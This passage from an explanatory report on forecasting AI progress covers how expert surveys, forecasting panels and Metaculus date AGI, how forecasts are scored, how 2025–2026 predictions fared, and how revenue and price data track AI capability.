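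Grace and colleagues then average the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ gives to the milestone arriving within $t$ years, the combined forecast of $n$ respondents is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The survey's headline date is the year in which $F$ reaches 50%. In this invented example, two respondents disagree by a factor of ten, and both have the simplest kind of gamma curve, in which the chance of arrival is the same every year until the milestone arrives:

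| | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| Respondent B | 15 years | 100 years | 332 years |
| Average of the two curves | 2.9 years | 26 years | 232 years |

The average of their two 50% dates would be 55 years, more than twice the 26 years that the averaged curve gives. The early part of the averaged curve comes almost entirely from the optimist and the late part from the sceptic. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027. A minority who thought this quite likely could have produced that figure, even if a typical respondent gave a lower probability.

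Researchers can also report the median answer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 round's medians for the full automation of labour as a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. These round numbers suggest that many respondents meant "a very long time" rather than a calculated figure. The averaged curve for the same round, which also includes people who answered a differently worded question, reached 50% after 120 years. Researchers have not settled on the best way to combine such answers, so AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report on it by Tom Adamczewski.

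### How the wording moves the date

Half of the respondents in 2023 received fixed probabilities and gave the years. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probabilities. Someone with a settled view should give the same forecast either way, but the respondents who filled in probabilities put the 50% date twice as far away:

| Question in the 2023 round | Years until 50% | Year |
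|---|---|---|
| Every task, respondents give years | 17 | 2040 |
| Every task, respondents give probabilities | 34 | 2057 |
| Every task, both groups combined | 24 | 2047 |
| All occupations, both groups combined | 93 | 2116 |

The two groups' dates differ by 17 years, which is more than the 13 years the combined date moved between 2022 and 2023. That move was still real, because both groups in 2023 gave earlier dates than the combined 2022 forecast, which was 37 years away.

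The difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is much harder to explain. Grace and colleagues define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the full automation of labour as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

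The order of the questions may help explain the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just pictured the hardest case, they may have given a later date. Respondents were also asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption when answering about tasks, but not about occupations. Sarma and colleagues mention the need for economic deployment, but this shouldn't explain the gap, since both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for it.

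The median respondent also gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the gap of almost seventy years between that milestone and machines being able to match people in every job.

The headline date uses only the question about tasks. AI Impacts acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that leaving out the occupation question biases the result. Weighting the two questions equally would give a date later than 2047. However, Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is a very demanding standard, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be both better and cheaper. AI could change the economy long before it meets that standard.

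Answers about specific tasks were much steadier. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics competition, moved earlier by one year on average, while the date for all tasks moved earlier by 13 years and the date for all occupations by 48. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The dates for all tasks and all occupations look more like loose impressions, which a year of striking news can shift a long way, than conclusions based on expectations about particular tasks.

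### Answers from December 2024

AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. They analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

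| Round | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The recent trend towards earlier dates is probably genuine, because the questions are nearly identical across rounds. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from a survey in 2012 and 2013, so the date from the latest round is early compared with AI Impacts' first rounds but not with every older survey.

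The respondents gave these answers in December 2024, 21 months before AI Impacts published them. They had seen OpenAI's first reasoning models but not GPT-5 or any version of Claude after 3.5. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen from about 143 to 173, nearly twice the rise from GPT-4 to o1. The 2042 date therefore shows what respondents thought when reasoning models were new, and it would be a mistake to quote it as what researchers think now.

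AI Impacts thinks its sample probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because it finds respondents through publications and those companies have been publishing less at these venues. These researchers know about unreleased models, which could make them better informed about the near future, but they also work for companies that benefit from high expectations.

A low response rate is a more general worry. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Suppose the 10% who replied in the latest round give a milestone a 50% chance by 2042, while the other 90% would have said 30%. The average for everyone invited would then be 32%.

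Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Her team also compared response rates across groups and found that people with an undergraduate degree from Asia responded at 84% of the usual rate. This group expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would move the forecast date slightly earlier. These checks make a large bias less likely, but most of them concern the questions about risk, and the team can't know what dates people who didn't respond would have given.

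### A panel that answers every month

When each survey round uses a new sample of authors, it is hard to tell whether researchers changed their minds or different researchers replied. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and score forecasts, instead surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include computer scientists, economists and technologists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of the panel and the general public. FRI also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

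LEAP members explain their forecasts in writing. If one economist puts the chance of some effect of AI by 2030 at 20% and another puts it at 60%, their explanations can show whether they disagree about the technology, how fast firms will adopt it, or what the question means.

Comparing experts with other groups helps to show what expertise contributes. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public's median answer was 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. Experts may expect more than the public because they know more about AI, or because people who choose to work on it already believed in its potential. Superforecasters offer a partial check on the second explanation, since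 FRI selects them for accuracy on other subjects rather than interest in AI.

In April and May 2026, FRI asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across a wide range of work. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median probability of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

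### What the panel's dates leave out

The year 2050 applies only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. A forecaster who holds exactly the two median views gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, a 50% chance by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is then

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to rise to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If the remaining probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2100, that happens in 2062. This is only an illustration, because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other. Still, reading 2050 as the date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not would overstate the experts' confidence.

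A published conditional date can move earlier even when the forecaster becomes more sceptical about AGI. Suppose our forecaster moves 20 percentage points from the years 2075–2100 to "after 2100 or never". The chance of AGI before 2100 falls from 80% to 60%, while the chance by 2050 stays at 40%. The conditional median moves from 2050 to the year in which the overall chance reaches 30%, which is earlier.

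FRI's definition is also demanding, because an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI that did so in 95% of these occupations would not qualify, so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level. Unlike AI Impacts' definition, FRI's leaves out physical work, which should make the date earlier, but it compares AI with some of the best professionals, which should make it later. We therefore can't tell from the dates of 2042 and 2050 which group is more optimistic.

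FRI lets panellists judge whether AGI exists, so it doesn't have to write a test today for a technology of the 2040s. But needing the panel to agree adds another delay, because people may go on disagreeing for years after a system meets the definition. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The sample is small, so these figures are rough, but they show how much earlier the dates become when the definition doesn't require AI to beat top professionals in every occupation.

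### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

Metaculus is a public forecasting platform where anyone can enter a prediction and later revise it. Its best-known AI questions define AGI by lists of tests. For the question on "weakly general AI", forecasters predict when a single system will be able to pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), solve common-sense language puzzles, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (the US college entrance exam), and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question on the "first general AI system" requires a longer and more adversarial Turing test, difficult exam and programming questions, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

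Lists like these make it clearer what would settle a question, but they can also miss what people care about. An AI could do most office work and still fail to qualify because nobody had built the required robot or tested it on an old video game. A system could also pass every test and still be unable to replace a single employee.

The forecast wait on both questions has become much shorter over the years. Sarma and colleagues report a fall from about 50 years to about 5 as of 2025, even under criteria that include robotics. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median of August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. If the forecast wait for the harder question was about five years in 2025, its date had moved from around 2030 to 2032 while the models kept improving. The five-year figure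 is too rough to support a firm conclusion, but the shift suggests that the dates do not move steadily earlier.

The table compares the forecasts with what each group was forecasting:

| Forecasters | Asked | Milestone | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 |
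| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as for LEAP experts | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |

The dates span 70 years, and the same people gave two of them that are 56 years apart. Much of this spread comes from differences in the milestone and the wording of the question.

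### How much weight the answers deserve

Grace defends her survey as a source of rough estimates. She argues that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide how strictly to regulate a technology, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated ones behind such decisions. Asking experts also has an advantage over extending a trend line, because their probabilities include the chance of a surprise. A planner who reads that experts give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by some date knows to prepare for both outcomes.

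A large number of respondents makes the result look more certain than it is. The confidence interval around the combined forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues caution that this reflects the larger sample, not growing agreement. A bigger sample gives a better estimate of average opinion without making that opinion more accurate. Because experts read the same papers and use the same models, many of them will be wrong in the same direction. If the errors of 1,580 respondents correlate at 0.2 (an invented figure), their answers contain about as much information as five independent ones.

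An organisation can also influence the answer through its choice of forecasters, even unintentionally. Sempere notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change from AI than the forecasters FRI chose for an earlier study of existential risk, although both groups consisted of people with good records on short-term questions.

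Sempere also doubts that skill at short-term questions carries over to distant ones. Forecasters improve by finding out whether they were right, which takes decades for a question about 2050. From questions that resolve within months, they learn that things usually change more slowly than people expect, and applying that lesson to AI could mislead them. He gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It doesn't happen in about 82% of decades, and in those decades a forecaster who said 0% every year has a better record than one who correctly said 2%. Selecting forecasters by their records could therefore favour those who always predict no change.

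Scores and prizes don't solve this. A prize for predicting that AI will create enormous wealth is worth little if everyone is already rich when the question resolves. Sempere adds that open platforms rarely pay forecasters well and often reward them for answering many questions, so forecasters spend little time on each. He still concludes that forecasting does reasonably well compared with other attempts to anticipate AI.

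The question of how fast experts should revise their views became pressing in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected statements from prominent researchers who had greatly shortened their timelines. Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Six months earlier, the median LEAP expert had forecast AGI in 2050.

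Cotra's forecast and the panel's aren't directly comparable, because Cotra followed one line of evidence to its conclusion and the panel gave an overall judgement. A slow response by the wider group could mean that it hadn't taken in new evidence or that it was rightly sceptical of a report with many redactions. Nor does a small group's fast response prove better judgement. Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world, and many of its members were reacting to the same report.

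LEAP is better than an occasional survey for showing whether other experts follow, because FRI can ask the same people the same question before and after such a report. FRI also asks about events only a few years away and measures how accurate each group turns out to be, as a Bloomberg article relayed by Insider.gr explains. Those scores can show whether the panel has been underestimating progress so far, though not whether 2050 is right.

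## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Several groups have compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026 with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated progress. The apparent size of their errors depends partly on how reviewers score the forecasts and which ones they include.

### Three ways to score a forecast

For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the simplest measure of a forecast's accuracy is the error of its median. If a forecaster's median is 60% and the best model scores 70%, the forecast was 10 points too low. But ten points can represent different amounts of progress. On the logistic curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rise from 2% to 12% requires almost five times as large an increase in capability as a rise from 50% to 60%.

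A median doesn't show how sure the forecaster was, so survey designers often ask for an interval as well. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the outcome. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time, the forecaster is overconfident. If they nearly always contain it, the intervals are too wide.

For yes-or-no questions, researchers commonly use the Brier score,

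$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Forecasters can expect the lowest, and therefore best, score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.16, compared with 0.17 for saying 90% and 0.20 for saying 60%.

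Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some questions are easier. Sempere cites a study in which experts scored 0.07 on questions about world politics 25 years ahead. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the questions concerned things that change slowly, and anyone who gives a 5% probability to events that happen 5% of the time will score about 0.05.

### A survey about 2025

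Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI reviewed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents were mostly junior people with some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They therefore expected much faster progress than the researchers AI Impacts surveys.

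Five questions were about the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, a score of 1 matches human experts. The starting scores in the table include results from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
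| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

These forecasts scored well. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual result 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks. However, only about four in ten respondents gave a usable interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

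Some of the accuracy was luck. The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact because it fell between the median of forecasts made before o3 came out, which was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards, which was about 10% too high. Epoch also measured the outcome with its own tests, while the starting score of 24% came from OpenAI. Epoch's highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

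The largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. From the few dozen written explanations, Epoch guesses that some respondents focused on how hard the benchmark was and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since skill at cyberattacks would bring them more scrutiny. The OSWorld forecast was also well off. Epoch called it fairly close when it had the result at 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%.

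SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which respondents predicted higher scores than models achieved. Epoch found this slightly puzzling. It doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the questions were faulty. OpenAI's later audit suggests the share was about 16%, so a score of 88% may have been nearly impossible without some memorised answers.

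Respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for autonomy risk, and a 30% chance that it would raise chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to measure forecasting skill.

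Survey respondents also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion, and only 57.7% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained that figure. The survey gave them an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling from the correct starting value of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

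### Superforecasters and experts since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record to check. Between June and October 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

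| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The climate questions suggest that careful forecasters don't underestimate every kind of technological change. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast of 0.32 million tonnes was closer than the experts' 0.60 million to the actual amount, 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

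In a more recent case, the median expert on LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, forecast in late 2025 that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive-programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The best model had solved none of the hard problems when *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025 soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

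That conclusion is probably right, but this result is weak evidence for it. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The reader also noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that models had solved.

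### Todd's comparison and the choice of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares published forecasts from several groups, including his own, with 18 months of results, but does not compute a formal score. He ranks superforecasters and the general public as the most pessimistic about progress, followed by AI experts, who also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies overestimated it, though in his view only slightly.

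| Forecast | Whose | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
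| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The last outcome is provisional because mathematicians have not yet validated OpenAI's solution and may take years to do so. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also treated percentage points as equal steps, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as a rise from 10% to 20%.

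His verdict on company leaders depends heavily on how he scores them. He writes that anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. But an event that takes 18 months instead of six takes three times as long as predicted, which is a large error for anyone planning around it. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is stricter and gives no credit for being nearly right. As of September 2026, it counted one hit among five settled public forecasts. The misses include predictions that AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site collects "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the extreme ones.

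Neither list is a random sample of what company leaders have said. Todd was defending the view that people underestimate AI, and someone who wanted to show the opposite could have picked other quotations. Publishing a fixed list of predictions in advance prevents this kind of selection. The State of AI Report publishes around ten a year and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69. However, it grades its own predictions, and its 48% hit rate is hard to judge without knowing how likely each prediction seemed when it was made.

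### How the AI 2027 scenario has fared

The scenario *AI 2027* makes enough numerical predictions to compare its pace of progress with the real one. A score of 100% means that real progress matches the scenario's pace, and 50% means that it is half as fast. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated a pace of roughly 65% on the quantitative measures, equivalent to about eight months of the scenario's progress in a year.

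The figure depends on how the graders combine the predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives 58% to 66% when each category of prediction counts equally, and a mean of 75% or a median of 84% when each individual prediction counts equally. The graders also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, so it is somewhat reassuring that they preferred the first method, which makes their predictions look less accurate.

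If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, rather than in 2027 as the scenario had it. Leaving aside any speed-up from AI, the authors expected slower growth in computing power and research staff to delay it further. By August they had raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%.

Even the low figures are good for forecasts of AI progress. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on most measures but was closer than forecasters who thought it absurdly aggressive. It underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it forecast a run rate of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The scenario described the course of events its authors considered most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast, so a pace below 100% is roughly what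 they should have expected.

### Whether extrapolation beats judgement

Long before anyone forecast benchmark scores, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that specialists making geopolitical forecasts had trouble beating simple extrapolation of past rates. This held for changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators, according to *Long range subjective probability*.

The 2022 tournament gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants with one algorithm that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

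This result does not apply directly to AI. The comparison covers all 38 questions, including ones on nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. On all five AI benchmarks in the survey about 2025, a prediction of no change would have been further from the result than the median forecast was.

For AI itself, the evidence favours extrapolation on benchmarks that already had a trend. Failure to use the trend seems to have contributed to the Cybench error, and Todd would have done better had he trusted the recent trend more. Ho and colleagues' straight line through the capability index was only slightly too low after a year. Extrapolation did badly on revenue, which grew faster than the trend. It could not be used for unsolved mathematics problems, because AI had no earlier successes to plot.

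The forecaster also has to decide which trend to extend. In early 2025, a forecaster could have extended the capability index's slower trend from before April 2024 or the faster one since. Extending the faster one turned out to be right, but choosing it took judgement, and its short record gave good reason for doubt. Forecasters can also overreact to recent gains. After o3's sudden jump on FrontierMath, many people raised their forecasts too far, including Epoch's reviewer, who in May 2025 expected a score well above 50%.

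A fair comparison of extrapolation with forecasters would use only AI questions and fix both the questions and the extrapolation rule in advance. These reviews mostly worked out what extrapolation would have predicted once the results were known, when it is easy to find a trend line that would have worked. For now, the best policy for forecasts a year or so ahead seems to be to start from the recent trend and depart from it only for a specific reason.

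### Why a good year says little about AGI

Accurate forecasts of 2025's benchmark scores are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. Scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, so one correct guess, such as that training with reinforcement learning would keep working, could make several forecasts accurate. The reviews also cover a period in which AI improved quickly throughout. Anyone who habitually guesses high will have looked skilled, and only a slowdown would show whether they had real insight.

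The largest problem is that AGI is a different target. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Their disagreement is largely about how much benchmarks reveal, so they could forecast the same scores. Suppose that both had given a 40% chance to a FrontierMath score between 35% and 45%. When the result came in at 40.7%, the odds between their views should have changed by a factor of

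$$\frac{0.4}{0.4} = 1$$

In other words, the result would be no evidence for either of them.

Forecasters' short-term scores give little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust. Survey respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others, yet the two groups scored about equally well. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about risks to humanity by 2100.

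Questions with later dates will be more informative, but they take years to resolve. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The 2022 tournament has a question for 2030 on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor, and if he doesn't, both groups will score almost perfectly.

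### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have themselves become good forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's ongoing test. These systems typically combine several language models with software that searches for information and weighs the models' answers. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

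ForecastBench scores don't show that AI systems can forecast AI progress. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases covering subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that some questions look up to ten years ahead, but those that have resolved are heavily weighted towards the shortest periods. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

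The closest evidence concerns scientific advances in general. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 advances in eight disciplines. In 79% of cases, GPT-5.4 correctly picked which of four methods would succeed. But no model was right more than 53% of the time about whether a described advance would happen by a given date. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

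All six models also dated advances too late, by 5 to 36 months on average. People made the same kind of error about AI benchmarks. The test may exaggerate the models' error, though, because its sample contains only advances that scientists had published by March 2026. If a model had predicted a breakthrough for 2025 that still hasn't happened, the sample would leave out that error in the other direction.

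## Revenue, prices and output as evidence of progress and impact

Economic data show how people use AI outside tests. Researchers can track AI companies' revenue, the price of a given level of capability and how much more programmers produce, and they can ask forecasters how AI will affect economic growth. But these data also depend on competition, the supply of chips and how quickly firms change the way they work.

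### Dating a milestone from revenue

Customers who keep paying for AI must find it useful, which a benchmark score can't establish. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues therefore began using revenue, alongside time horizons and uplift, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the model combined them into one forecast.

A revenue forecast needs an exchange rate between revenue and capability. In 2025 the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, while the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 12.4 points. That is equivalent to a tenfold rise in revenue for every 18 points. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion and the index had gained another 7.4 points, or tenfold for every 14 points. If revenue grows tenfold for every $k$ points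 and the index rises by $r$ points a year, the wait until revenue goes from $R_0$ to $R^*$ is

$$T = \frac{k}{r}\,\log_{10}\left(\frac{R^*}{R_0}\right)$$

The table applies this to a leading company with a run rate of $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's in September 2026, and an index that rises 14 points a year. The revenue targets are invented, since no company has had an Automated Coder yet.

| Revenue at which the Automated Coder arrives | Wait if revenue grows tenfold per 15 points | Wait if it grows tenfold per 30 points |
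|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 11 months | 23 months |
| $1 trillion | 15 months | 31 months |
| $3 trillion | 21 months | 43 months |

Forecasters have to assume that growth will slow at some point, because three trillion dollars is already about a tenth of US GDP, and one more tenfold rise would make a single company's revenue about as large as US GDP. But nobody knows when the slowdown will start, and its timing affects the results in the table more than the choice of target does.

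Some of the revenue figures are uncertain too. OpenAI's chief financial officer confirmed a figure of over $20 billion for 2025, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The more recent figures are less certain because they come from unnamed sources, cited by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) and by Axios in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). The forecast isn't very sensitive to such errors. If Anthropic's true figure were half as large, the dates in the middle column would be only about four months later.

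A bigger problem is that revenue can change when capability doesn't. If a company halves its price and customers then use three times as much, its revenue rises by half with the same model. Competition can also keep revenue flat while capability rises, because rivals with equally good models may undercut each other. A company that is short of chips has to turn customers away or charge more, so its revenue may depend for a while on how fast it can open data centres. Fast revenue growth is good evidence that customers find AI more useful than before, but it doesn't show how close the models are to replacing programmers.

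### What a fixed level of capability costs

Price data can show how quickly a given level of performance becomes cheap enough for everyday use. Published estimates of the yearly fall in price differ enormously, largely because researchers measure the prices of different things.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for all the models on sale, like those that statistical agencies use for computers. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), an Epoch AI report on the cheapest way to complete tasks to a given standard.

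| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A token from the cheapest model that reaches a given score | From April 2023 | 9x to 900x, depending on the score |
| Emberson and Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given performance on tasks | Since 2023 | About 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5x to 10x |
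| Zhu | A token from any model on sale, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7x |

The 2025 estimates differ partly because newer models use more tokens. Suppose a model answers a set of questions for $10, and a year later another model gets the same score at a tenth of the price per token but uses three times as many tokens. The answers then cost $3, rather than the $1 they would have cost if token use had stayed the same.

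Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each model's token use by its price and fitted the equation

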